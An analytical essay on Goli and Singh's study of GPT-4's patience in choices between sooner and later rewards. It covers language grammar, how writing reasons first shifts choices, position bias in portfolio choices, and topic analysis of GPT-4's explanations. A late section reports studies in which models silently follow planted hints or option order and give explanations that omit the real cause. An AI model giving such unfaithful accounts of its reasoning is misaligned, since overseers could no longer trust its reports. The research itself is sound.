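People's choices can also imply yearly discount rates above 100%, so such a rate doesn't by itself set GPT-4 apart from them. Harrison and colleagues mention experiments with delays of less than a year in which typical rates ran from about 13% to billions of percent. The extreme figures mostly come from short delays, for which people find it hard to convert a few extra dollars into a yearly rate. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with studies that used time frames similar to theirs, which seems right. But four of their nine delays were shorter than six months, the shortest delay in the Danish experiment.

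### Grammar and patience

Linguists classify languages like German, which allow the present tense for future events, as having weak future-time reference, and languages like English as having strong future-time reference. The distinction isn't sharp, since English speakers also say "I'm leaving tomorrow" (Ayres, Kricheli-Katz and Regev, 2022).

The economist Chen (2011) proposed that this feature of grammar affects how much people save. If a language makes its speakers mark the future separately, the future may feel further away and matter less to them. Among people with the same demographics, family structure, and countries of birth and residence, Chen found that speakers of weak-marking languages were 30% more likely to have saved in a given year.

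However, related languages share both grammar and culture. Chen later worked with Roberts and Winters on *Future tense and economic decisions* (2015), which criticizes the original analysis for treating each language as independent evidence. Banerjee and Urminsky cite that paper for the view that shared culture explains at least part of the correlation.

Experiments on this question have had mixed results. Ayres and colleagues found that bilingual people valued the future less when addressed in the language with stronger future marking. Clist criticized the published version, and Ayres and colleagues (2025) replied. Switching languages can also bring other cultural associations to mind, so several laboratory studies used one language and varied only the tense of the instructions. They found no significant effect on patience.

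Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, measured how much speakers of English and Dutch used the future tense. They concluded, contrary to Chen, that using it makes people discount the future less.

GPT-4's estimates agree with Chen's original pattern, but more weakly than the table of intervals might suggest. Without explanations, the midpoints for the two groups of languages differ by about 0.25, and the widths of the intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.18. With explanations, the difference shrinks to 0.10, which is less than its margin of error of 0.12. Changing the elicitation method moved the estimates at least twice as much as changing the language group.

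Those margins are also too small to support a claim about grammar, because many of the languages are related. Chen's first analysis was too confident for the same reason. Among the ten weak-marking languages, Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and German are close relatives, as are Finnish and Estonian, and Malay and Indonesian. The ten therefore amount to about five independent cases, and GPT-4 was unusually patient in Malay.

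In English, the options begin "Receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now", which is not in the future tense. If the language did affect GPT-4's patience, the cause is therefore more likely to be what GPT-4 had learned from text in that language than the tense of the question. That text could reflect real differences in how speakers of different languages think about money, or differences in what they write about. The quality of GPT's translations could also have contributed.

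### Estimates between 100% and 200%

The interest rates offered in the experiment rose in steps to 100% and then jumped to 200%. Three of the four pooled intervals lie entirely between those two rates, and the fourth starts between them and ends above 200%.

Two respondents who answered without noise, one discounting at 110% a year and the other at 190%, would both refuse every offer up to 100% and accept every offer at 200%. Their answers to all 63 questions would be identical, so no analysis could tell them apart. The whole difference between 1.83 and 1.29 must therefore come from the answers that depart from this pattern and the choice model's assumptions about how such departures arise.

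Suppose that with a twelve-month delay GPT-4 chose the later option 20% of the time at 100% interest and 60% of the time at 200%. The choice model estimates that GPT-4 would be indifferent at 174%, while a curve in which the log-odds of choosing the later option rise linearly with the interest rate gives 177%. As long as the two shares fall on either side of 50%, the true rate is between the two interest rates and the choice of curve makes little difference to the estimate.

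A more serious assumption is that only the length of the delay makes waiting unattractive. A respondent might discount at the Danish 28%, with $\mu = 0.25$, but also have a fixed reluctance to choose the later option, however short the wait. If this reluctance divides the odds of choosing that option by 24, the respondent takes the 2,000 tokens after twelve months 20% of the time. A respondent with a discount rate of 183% and no such reluctance would also take them 20% of the time.

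GPT-3.5 seems to have had something like this reluctance, so it would not be surprising in GPT-4. Longer delays would reveal it. At 100% interest and a 36-month delay, the respondent with the fixed reluctance chooses the later option about 90% of the time, while the one who discounts at 183% chooses it less than 2% of the time. Goli and Singh show GPT-4's choices by language and by interest rate, but not by delay. Their replication files should make it possible to compare its choices across delays, which would test the estimated rates better than narrower confidence intervals would.

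### Less impatience or more noise

GPT-4 might have chosen the later reward more often after an explanation because it valued later rewards more, or because its choices had become more random. The choice model also helps to separate these possibilities. The table shows the model's predictions for four combinations of discount rate and noise, averaged over the nine delays. The predictions are calculated from the formula, and GPT-4's actual shares at each interest rate may differ.

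| Interest rate offered | $\delta=1.95$, $\mu=0.1$ | $\delta=1.95$, $\mu=0.75$ | $\delta=0.90$, $\mu=0.1$ | $\delta=1.34$, $\mu=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 27% | 11% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% | 32% | 21% | 30% |
| 100% | 16% | 38% | 62% | 41% |
| 200% | 54% | 51% | 86% | 64% |
| Average over all seven rates | 16% | 34% | 34% | 34% |

With a discount rate of $\delta=1.95$ and noise of $\mu=0.1$, the predictions come close to GPT-4's average share in standard conjoint. Either raising only the noise to 0.75 or lowering only the discount rate to 0.90 gives about the average share that GPT-4 reached with explanations. The averages alone are therefore consistent with either more patience or more randomness in GPT-4's choices.

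Goli and Singh found a steeper response to interest with explanations, which fits greater patience better than extra noise. Extra noise leaves the share at 200% interest near one half and raises the others towards it, so the rise from the lowest offer to the highest shrinks from 48 percentage points to 24. A lower discount rate makes the rise larger. The estimates of $\delta$ also favour patience, because added noise alone should have left them roughly unchanged.

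Noise may still have increased along with patience. The estimated discount rates with explanations average about 1.34 over the two groups of languages. At that rate, the choice model needs a $\mu$ of about 0.4 to produce an average share of 34%, which is four times the noise in the combination that fits standard conjoint. Some of this noise could reflect differences between languages, since pooling a patient language with an impatient one looks like inconsistency in a single respondent.

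The calculation is rough, because the fitting procedure gives more weight to long delays and may not reproduce the average share exactly. Between 5% and 100% interest, the combination with $\mu=0.4$ does respond more steeply than the one for standard conjoint, changing by 18 points compared with 10. But over the full range up to 200%, it responds less steeply, changing by 41 points compared with 48, which may be a misfit.

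If GPT-4's choices with explanations rose more steeply all the way to 200%, a model with one discount rate and one noise parameter per method does not describe both sets of choices well. A better model would probably show a change in the same direction, but I would not expect it to produce the same figures of 183% and 129%.

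## Why writing reasons first can change the choice

GPT-4 became more patient when it explained itself first partly because of how language models sample text, and one formula is enough to explain that part. It is harder to say how the written reasons affect the choice, and whether the result is closer to a preference the model already had.

### Sampling an answer with and without reasons

Write $x$ for an answer-only prompt and $a$ for an option. The reply is one draw from the distribution $p(a \mid x)$. With a prompt $x'$ that asks for reasons, the model first draws an explanation $r$ and then draws a choice given that explanation. Over many runs, the probability of choosing $a$ is an average over all the explanations the model could write:

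$$p(a \mid x') = \sum_r p(r \mid x')\; p(a \mid x', r)$$

Take an invented model that must choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and 2,000 tokens in thirteen. When it may only give a number, it picks the later reward 16% of the time. When it has to give reasons, 70% of its explanations dwell on the risk of waiting, and the other 30% on the doubling of the reward. After the first kind of explanation it picks the later reward 10% of the time, and after the second kind 90%. The overall share is

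$$0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 0.34$$

The share has more than doubled, even though most of the explanations argue against waiting.

The two shares need not agree, because the model computes its answer-only reply directly from a prompt with no reasons in it. They would agree if that reply were an average over the reasons the model might have given. Goli and Singh give a similar account of how explanations affect GPT-4's choices. Once the model has listed considerations such as uncertainty and opportunity cost, its choice is conditional on a conversation that contains them.

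Writing reasons first also changes where the randomness in the choice comes from. In the example, the variance of the choice is $0.34 \times 0.66$, or about 0.224. Among explanations of the same kind, it is 0.09. The remaining 60% of the variance comes from which kind of explanation the model wrote. A researcher could estimate this split for a real model by holding each explanation fixed and drawing the final answer several times.

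Fitting a single discount rate and a single noise parameter to these runs would make a mixture of two fairly firm respondents look like one erratic respondent. This may partly explain why fitting GPT-4's choices with explanations seemed to require a higher noise parameter as well as a lower discount rate.

### What the reasons could be doing

Writing reasons first may change the choice by giving the model room to do arithmetic. To find the yearly interest rate when the choice is between 1,000 tokens and 8,000 tokens three years later, the model has to take a cube root. The reward doubles every year, which is a yearly interest rate of 100%. If arithmetic explains the shift, the shift should be larger at 36 months than at 12, where the rate is easy to see, and it should almost vanish when the prompt states the rate. But even after calculating the rate, the model must still decide whether it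 is high enough to justify waiting. Arithmetic could therefore explain why GPT-4 responded more steeply to interest, but it could explain greater patience only if GPT-4 had been underestimating the rates when it answered directly.

Alternatively, the explanation may bring up attributes that had little effect on the direct answer, such as inflation or the chance that the payment never comes. The direction of the shift would then depend on which attributes come up. A researcher could reproduce the shift without any reasoning by listing the same attributes in a prompt that asks only for an answer.

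The instruction itself may instead change the role the model takes on. "Think step by step" sounds more like an exam than a survey, so a model that has learned from both kinds of text may answer as a more careful respondent would. If so, the instruction matters more than the written reasons, and much of the shift should remain when the model has to choose first and explain afterwards.

Finally, the first sentences may commit the model to an option. After an opening such as "A year is a long time to wait", the model is more likely to defend the sooner reward than the later one. An answer extracted right after that opening should then usually match the final answer, and replacing the opening should often change the final answer. But commitment alone wouldn't change how often the model chooses the later reward. If 16% of openings favoured waiting and the model always followed its opening, it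 would still choose the later reward 16% of the time. For that share to change, something else would have to change the openings.

There is some evidence of commitment from outside economics. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, started from a rule for rational belief. If $b_0$ is a reasoner's belief before thinking and $b_1$ its belief afterwards, then

$$E[\,b_1 - b_0 \mid b_0\,] = 0$$

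Someone who can predict that more thought will raise their estimate should raise it now. He et al. had a second model score the belief expressed at the start and end of each reasoning text, then regressed the change on the starting score. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to reinforce the initial view. They found this pattern widely, in forecasts of events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and predictions of which papers a conference would accept. Chain of thought was among the techniques more prone to it.

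Random errors in the scoring are unlikely to explain this result, because errors in the starting score lower the slope. However, the rule applies to beliefs, and extending it to a choice between rewards means treating the direct answer as a forecast of what the model would choose on reflection. Nobody trained the model to make that forecast.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) offers weaker evidence. When models answered incorrectly on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The paper interprets this as confirmation bias. But reasoning is longer at high effort, so an answer that appears after the same number of words comes earlier as a percentage.

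When a model stops reasoning may also depend on the answer it has reached so far. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their estimates, found that longer reasoning went with less bias in eight of nine questions put to Claude Opus 4.7. The study attributes this to where the first estimate fell, rather than to length itself. Reasoning ran longer when the first estimate was on what the study calls the "bad" side of a threshold, and those runs also ended with less bias. Such a stopping rule can have a large effect. If an estimate is equally likely to fall on either side, and the model draws a second one only when the first falls on the side it doesn't favour, the final estimate will be on the favoured side 75% of the time.

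### Token scores as utilities

A change in choices could reflect a change in what the model values, in how firmly it chooses, or in how much the order of the options matters. Buchanan and Foster give a way to distinguish these three explanations for choices between investment portfolios.

They begin with a proof that softmax sampling is a random utility model. In such a model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. For a language model, the fixed part is the token's score $u_i$:

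$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and the shocks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. For a fixed value of token $i$'s shock, each other token loses to token $i$ if its own shock is small enough. Because the shocks are independent, the chance that all the other tokens lose is the product of their separate chances of losing. Averaging that product over all possible values of token $i$'s shock gives the probability that token $i$ is chosen, which is exactly the softmax formula.

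This holds for any scores, including random ones. It lets researchers use economists' tools on a model's scores, but they still need to test whether the scores behave like utilities. It also applies to only one token at a time. When a model writes reasons first, its choice probabilities are an average over many logit models, one for each explanation it could write. Economists call this a mixed logit, and it generally doesn't behave like a single logit.

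For two portfolios, let $m$ be the expected return and $s$ the standard deviation, both in percent, and let $R = m^2 + s^2$. Buchanan and Foster then write the gap between the scores for A and B as

$$u_A - u_B = \alpha + \kappa\,\big[(m_A - m_B) - \beta\,(R_A - R_B)\big]$$

The taste parameter $\beta$ measures dislike of risk. The scale $\kappa$ sets how strongly a difference in value moves the scores, so a high $\kappa$ corresponds to low noise. The position bias $\alpha$ is the advantage a portfolio gets from being listed first, as A. Swapping the portfolios reverses the sign of the part in brackets but does not change $\alpha$, so half the difference between the two gaps gives the effect of the portfolios' values, and half their sum gives the effect of position.

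Their sample prompt offers a safer portfolio, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with 12% and 20%. A model with $\beta = 0.0167$ would value the two equally. All twelve models had a lower $\beta$, so they valued the riskier portfolio more. With position bias removed, the estimates imply that Google's Gemma 4 31B would choose it more than 99.9% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B only 53%. Llama's $\beta$ was about twice Gemma's, but most of the difference between these rates comes from Llama's scale, which was nearly forty times smaller.

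### Which consistency tests the models passed

All twelve models always favoured portfolios with more return and less risk. They also passed a test of continuity. As one portfolio improved step by step from clearly worse than another to clearly better, the chance of choosing it went from below 50% to above 50%. The models' rankings were rarely circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst, with consistent rankings in 86% of the sets of three portfolios that Buchanan and Foster could score, and four models had no circular rankings.

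The models failed mainly when the presentation changed but the portfolios did not. For example, adding an inferior third portfolio shifted the odds between the other two. Most models, including Qwen 3 14B, also split their choices very unevenly between identical portfolios. On a scale where 1 means an even split, GPT-4o scored 0.009, while Llama 3.1 8B scored highest at 0.836, which corresponds to a split of roughly 58 to 42.

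Position mattered most when the choice was close. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places. The models never did this when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did it in 14% of pairs when they had to weigh return against risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were equal on the fitted utility scale.

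Risk preferences were not always stable either. When a compact layout replaced full sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, and the model went from clearly risk-averse to almost risk-neutral. The changes were smaller for most of the other open-weight models.

### Position bias after an explanation

Buchanan and Foster then had four open-weight models explain their reasoning before choosing. The table converts each estimate of $\alpha$ into $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$, the probability of choosing the first option when the two are equally good.

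| Model | $\alpha$, answer only | First option chosen | $\alpha$, reasons first | First option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 54% | 2.628 | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 59% | 1.520 | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 67% | 2.134 | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | 58% | −1.141 | 24% |

The scale $\kappa$ also rose in all four models, but a general increase in the size of the scores can't fully explain the change in the advantage of first place. Dividing $\alpha$ by $\kappa$ expresses that advantage in units of utility, each worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. For Llama, first place was worth about 4.5 points without an explanation and 14 with one. Qwen went from about 1 point in favour of the first option to 2 in favour of the second.

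The answer-only estimates imply that Llama chooses the riskier portfolio over the safer one 49% of the time when the riskier one is listed second and 57% when it is listed first. When Llama explains its reasoning before choosing, the figures are 15% and 97%. The average over the two orders only rises from 53% to 56%, so a researcher who balanced the order and reported only the average would conclude that reasoning had changed almost nothing.

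These probabilities need some caution because $\alpha$ averages over many pairs, and position bias varies among them. Without explanations, Qwen's estimate changed from 0.305 to about −1 when Buchanan and Foster drew a different sample of portfolios, so its reversal in the table may have little to do with reasoning. The other three models' estimates hardly changed with the sample.

The conversion could also overstate how often the final choices follow position. After writing a page of argument for one option, a model is often nearly certain of its answer. If the log-odds after each explanation were either 10 or −10, an average of 2.628 would mean the model chose the first option 63% of the time, not 93%. Counting the final choices in each order would show how often they follow position.

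Buchanan and Foster suggest that explanations may rationalise the position bias or make the choice depend on the path the text takes. This resembles commitment, but if their figures reflect final choices, commitment can't fully explain them. A model that leaned towards the first option in 54% of its openings and always stuck to that leaning would choose the first option 54% of the time. For the figure to reach 93%, the openings would have to favour the first option more than the direct answers did, perhaps because explanations usually begin with the option listed first.

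Reasoning doesn't always make position matter more. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers they had to find among several documents. The performance of models trained to reason varied less with the position of the right document. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such models, when judging answers, tended to favour the last one listed. Position swayed them much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. On a factual question, reasoning can lead to evidence that outweighs position, but no such evidence exists when two portfolios are equally attractive.

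### People who give reasons

Psychologists ran similar experiments on people decades ago. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while others explained why they had chosen their university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between students' and experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had written about their major and 0.11 for those who had written about the jams.

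In a second experiment, 243 students chose courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler attribute this to two effects. Analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. In the portfolio model, the first effect would change tastes ($\beta$) and the second would lower $\kappa$. $\kappa$ rose in all four models that explained their portfolio choices, though only slightly in Gemma 2, so they showed no sign of the second effect. $\beta$ fell in Llama and Ministral and rose in Gemma 2 and Qwen.

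Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of a good preference, because people are entitled to like a jam that experts don't. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore measured satisfaction instead. They let 43 women choose a poster to keep from two of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones. Among the women who had not analysed the posters, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had first written down their reasons. About three and a half weeks later, the women who had written down reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others.

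Wilson and colleagues think people wrote down whatever was easy to put into words. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although hardly any women chose those posters when they hadn't analysed them first. The attitude expressed in a woman's reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with her later ratings. The effects were strongest among women with little education in art.

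The later regret is harder to explain. If it arose because writing reasons had changed some women's choices, those who wrote reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy as the others, but they too were less satisfied on average. However, the groups are small, and Wilson and colleagues warn that the women's own choices determined which group they were in.

The MIT Press Reader raises other doubts about the jam study. The students may have matched their ratings to their reasons to appear consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may not have remembered each jam clearly. Five participants in an early version gave their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

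In studies of people, experimenters want to exclude the wish to appear consistent. The equivalent in a language model is its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, which is one of the effects under study. As with people, some merits of an option may also be easier for a model to put into words than others. A model's explanations of a choice about money probably draw on what people often write about money, where "a bird in the hand" and "compound interest" are both stock phrases.

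### Finding a preference or making one

In the poster experiment, researchers could check which choice was better because the women lived with their posters for several weeks. That check isn't possible with a model, which doesn't keep what it chooses. A model also goes back to its answer-only reply as soon as the reasons are removed from the conversation, so going back isn't evidence that the direct answer was truer. Buchanan and Foster call what they measured a default preference, which a model has before it reasons about the task. They leave open whether it persists when the model deliberates.

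If reasoning finds a preference the model already had, explanations written independently for the same question should mostly lead to the same option, even when they give different reasons. Reversing the order of the options or asking for the drawbacks first should make little difference. If reasoning helps to create the preference, the choice should depend on which considerations the model writes first, and different explanations should lead to different options.

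By this standard, the larger position bias in the portfolio test suggests that writing reasons first created a preference, at least for three small models. GPT-4's results are more ambiguous. Its steeper response to interest rates could mean that written arithmetic helped it apply an existing preference, but arguments it came up with while writing could produce the same result.

Moving explanations between prompts would be more informative. A researcher could save the explanations from one set of runs, remove any sentence that states the choice, and paste the rest into answer-only prompts. If the choices follow the pasted text, the content of the reasons is changing them. If they stay near the answer-only share, it matters more that the model was told to reason, or that it chose at the end of its own text. Pasting in only the calculations, and then only the other arguments, would separate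 the effect of arithmetic from the effect of arguments about the options' attributes.

A model with a known preference would provide a more direct check. Buchanan and Foster made two by training Llama 3.1 8B further so that its scores matched a chosen level of risk aversion. With a target $\beta$ of 0.0045, they measured 0.00456 on portfolios the model had not seen in training. They did not report an estimate for when the model explained itself before choosing. If that estimate stayed near the target, it would suggest that a model can reason first and still choose according to its existing preference. If it drifted, the cause might be either the reasoning or the training, which adjusted only the scores for an immediate one-letter answer and may not have affected the model's arguments.

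## What the written explanations reveal about the choice

Goli and Singh used chain-of-thought conjoint to collect 13,860 written explanations from GPT-4 along with its choices. They think the explanations can suggest what makes people more or less patient. In one example, GPT-4 compared 1,000 tokens in one month with 1,562 tokens in 25 months. It wrote first about how urgently it might need the tokens, then about what it could earn by investing the smaller sum early.

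### Sorting the explanations into topics

To compare explanations in 22 languages, Goli and Singh had a separate instance of GPT translate them into English. They removed numbers, very short words and common words such as "the", and cut the remaining words to their stems, so "investing" and "investment" both became "invest".

They then applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding themes in a large collection of texts. It treats a topic as a set of word probabilities and a text as a mixture of topics. If text $d$ draws a share $\theta_{dk}$ of its words from topic $k$, and topic $k$ produces the word $w$ with probability $\phi_{kw}$, the probability that any given word in the text is $w$ is

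$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

Suppose "risk" makes up 4% of the words in one topic and 0.2% in another. A text that draws 70% of its words from the first topic and 30% from the second should use "risk" for about 2.9% of its words. Researchers can observe only the word counts, so the method starts by assuming that the mix of topics in each text follows a Dirichlet distribution, then searches for topics and mixtures that would make those counts likely. Researchers choose the number of topics in advance and name each topic afterwards by looking at its most probable words.

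Goli and Singh chose four topics and gave two of them the same label:

| Topic | Some of its most probable word stems | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | risk, uncertainti, chang, chip | Risk and uncertainty |
| 2 | option, wait, earlier, invest | Investment and opportunity cost |
| 3 | need, urgent, immedi, financi | Urgent and immediate needs |
| 4 | money, invest, earn, opportun | Investment and opportunity cost |

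The twenty most probable words in topic 2 give little support for its label. Most would appear in any explanation of a choice, and only "invest" points clearly to opportunity cost.

The method also ignores word order, so "there is no risk" and "the risk is too great" both count towards the risk topic. Because Goli and Singh removed the numbers, an explanation that correctly calculates the interest rate can look the same as one that gets it wrong. The topics therefore can't show whether written arithmetic made GPT-4 more patient.

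### How the topics changed with the offer

As the delay between the rewards grew, more of the text was about risk and less was about opportunity cost, while the share about urgency hardly changed. As the interest rate rose, more of the text was about urgency and less was about opportunity cost, while the share about risk stayed flat.

The three shares add up to one, so a topic can lose share even if GPT-4 writes as much about it as before. But if GPT-4 had only added sentences about risk at longer delays, urgency would have lost share too. Urgency's share did not fall, so GPT-4 probably wrote less about opportunity cost relative to urgency.

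The results for interest rates show why it is risky to assume that a topic GPT-4 mentions often caused its choice. Urgent need is a reason to take the sooner reward, yet GPT-4 wrote more about it at high interest rates, where it chose the later reward more often. It may have mentioned urgency mainly as an exception, as in "unless you need the tokens right away, wait". A frequent topic may therefore be a reason that GPT-4 considered but did not follow.

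### Risk and the two groups of languages

GPT-4 had been slightly less patient in languages with strong future marking, such as English, than in those with weak marking. To look for a reason, Goli and Singh ran this regression for each topic:

$$Y_k = \alpha S_k + \eta_{d_k i_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $Y_k$ is the topic's share in explanation $k$ divided by its average share, and $S_k$ is 1 for a strong-marking language and 0 otherwise. The term $\eta_{d_k i_k}$ restricts the comparison to explanations for the same delay and interest rate. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the difference between strong-marking and other languages, as a fraction of the topic's average share.

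| Topic | Difference in strong-marking languages | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and uncertainty | −20.9% | 2.5 |
| Opportunity cost | +13.8% | 1.5 |
| Urgency | −8.3% | 2.1 |

Goli and Singh suggest that the two groups differ in patience mainly because they differ in aversion to risk and uncertainty. They cite research that found that risk-taking by companies and banks differs between the two language groups.

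GPT-4 was less patient in the languages where it wrote less about risk. This does not fit the simplest version of this account, in which bringing up risk made GPT-4 choose the sooner reward, because it should then have been more patient in those languages.

Opportunity cost fits the choices better. The chance to invest the smaller sum early is a reason not to wait, and GPT-4 wrote more about it in the less patient group and less about it at high interest rates, where it waited more often. Risk has the largest difference in the table only because each difference is relative to the topic's own average. The shares add up to one, so the increase in opportunity cost must equal the decreases in risk and urgency combined. If each of the four original topics made up a quarter of the text, opportunity cost gained about 7 percentage points, while risk lost 5 and urgency 2.

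The comparison shows only that the amount of text about risk cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. Risk could still affect individual choices. Within each language, explanations with more text about risk could lead to the sooner reward more often, while something else makes the strong-marking group less patient.

With only 22 languages, the difference in risk is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Translation may explain part of the difference. "Chip" is among the top twenty words of the risk topic and no other, so languages in which translation turned "tokens" into "chips" may score higher on risk regardless of what GPT-4 wrote about risk.

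Goli and Singh had ten explanations for every combination of language, delay and interest rate, but they did not relate the topics in an explanation to the choice that followed it. They could have checked whether GPT-4 took the sooner reward more often when it wrote more about risk. Even a clear correlation would not show whether writing about risk led GPT-4 to choose the sooner reward, or whether it wrote about risk because it was already likely to choose that reward.

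### Whether the reasons report what drove the answer

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation's steps must affect the answer, that the answer must depend on them, and that they must include every important cause. The researchers also ask that the reasoning follow sound standards, though a model that reasons badly could still describe its reasoning accurately.

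Barez and colleagues describe an influential early test in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

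Models trained to reason explain their choices more fully, but they still leave a lot out. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) planted an answer in the prompt, and models usually adopted it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The results also depend on which text researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, found words related to the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers.

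*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, the hint might lead the model to a real argument for the suggested option, and that argument might then determine the answer. A model can also mention a hint in a final check even though the hint had no influence on its answer.

A more direct test changes the model's internal state instead of its text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) made changes that should produce a specific new answer if the model was using a stated step. By this test, 76.9% of the steps mattered in Qwen3-4B, while changes at random positions gave a figure of 11.3%. Editing the written text instead gave 88.2%, so tests that only edit text may exaggerate faithfulness. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of the steps mattered, and the share fell to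 30% on the longest problems.

The written steps can therefore influence a model's choice even when the text omits other causes. The same is plausible for GPT-4, whose written reasons could have shifted its choices towards the later reward without accounting for the effect of the options' order.

### Stated reasons and measured weights

Goli and Singh's topic analysis assumes that what GPT-4 writes about most shows what matters most. Two studies from 2026 test a similar assumption by comparing stated reasons with the weights that choices imply.

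Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason. They varied the hotels' attributes and order at random, so they could measure how much each affected the recommendation. They then counted how often 35,223 stated reasons mentioned each attribute. The rank correlation between how often an attribute was mentioned and how much it affected the recommendation ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

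That is decent agreement, but guest rating and price had by far the largest effects, and most people would have guessed those two. Agreement was worse for less obvious influences. A hotel's place in the list accounted for 4.1% of total importance, but no model mentioned it in more than 0.7% of its reasons. Brand accounted for 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons. Counting the topics GPT-4 mentions could be misleading in the same way.

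Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested individual choices by having models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A logit model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of the new ones. The language model named the attribute with the most influence in the fitted model only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, the top attributes had nearly equal influence. When one attribute clearly dominated, the language model named a different one in only 11% of cases.

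Freedman and Toni also removed attributes to see which ones mattered. In 314 cases where the fitted model and the language model's explanation identified different attributes, removing the one identified by the fitted model changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the one named in the explanation changed it 36.0% of the time. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the models' choices also varied when only the order of the prompt or the random draw changed.

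In three of the four model families, the named attribute matched more often with reasoning switched on. For Ministral 3 it matched less often, but that comparison used two separately trained versions of the model. The models named the attribute after choosing, so the results apply less directly to GPT-4's explanations, which came before its choices.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the most favourable evidence. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other language models served as the observers, and made predictions for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

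$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 30%, because 9 of the 30 missing percentage points have been recovered. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders.

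Models can also describe preferences that they could not have guessed from common sense. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o on choices that followed randomly generated attribute weights, without showing it the weights. The weights it later reported correlated at 0.54 with those its choices implied, and at 0.74 after training on accurate reports. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences.

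GPT-4's explanations therefore probably contain some information about its choices, especially about amounts and delays. They are a poor way to detect influences that people rarely cite as reasons, such as the order of the options. Asking the model a follow-up question doesn't establish whether its explanation is accurate. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained one of its choices between sooner and later rewards. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had given "a typical response" and then explained the reasoning consistent with it. That reply may be true, but it could be inaccurate in the same way as the first explanation.

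### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Goli and Singh propose using explanations to find factors that might influence people, then testing those factors on human subjects. In the INFORMS release, Goli said this could lead to "more targeted and insightful human subject research". The proposal does not require faithful explanations, because a factor can be worth testing even if the explanation that suggested it misdescribes GPT-4's own choice. This makes it more careful than papers that rely on chain-of-thought reasoning as an account of how a model works, which Barez and colleagues estimate make up 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning.

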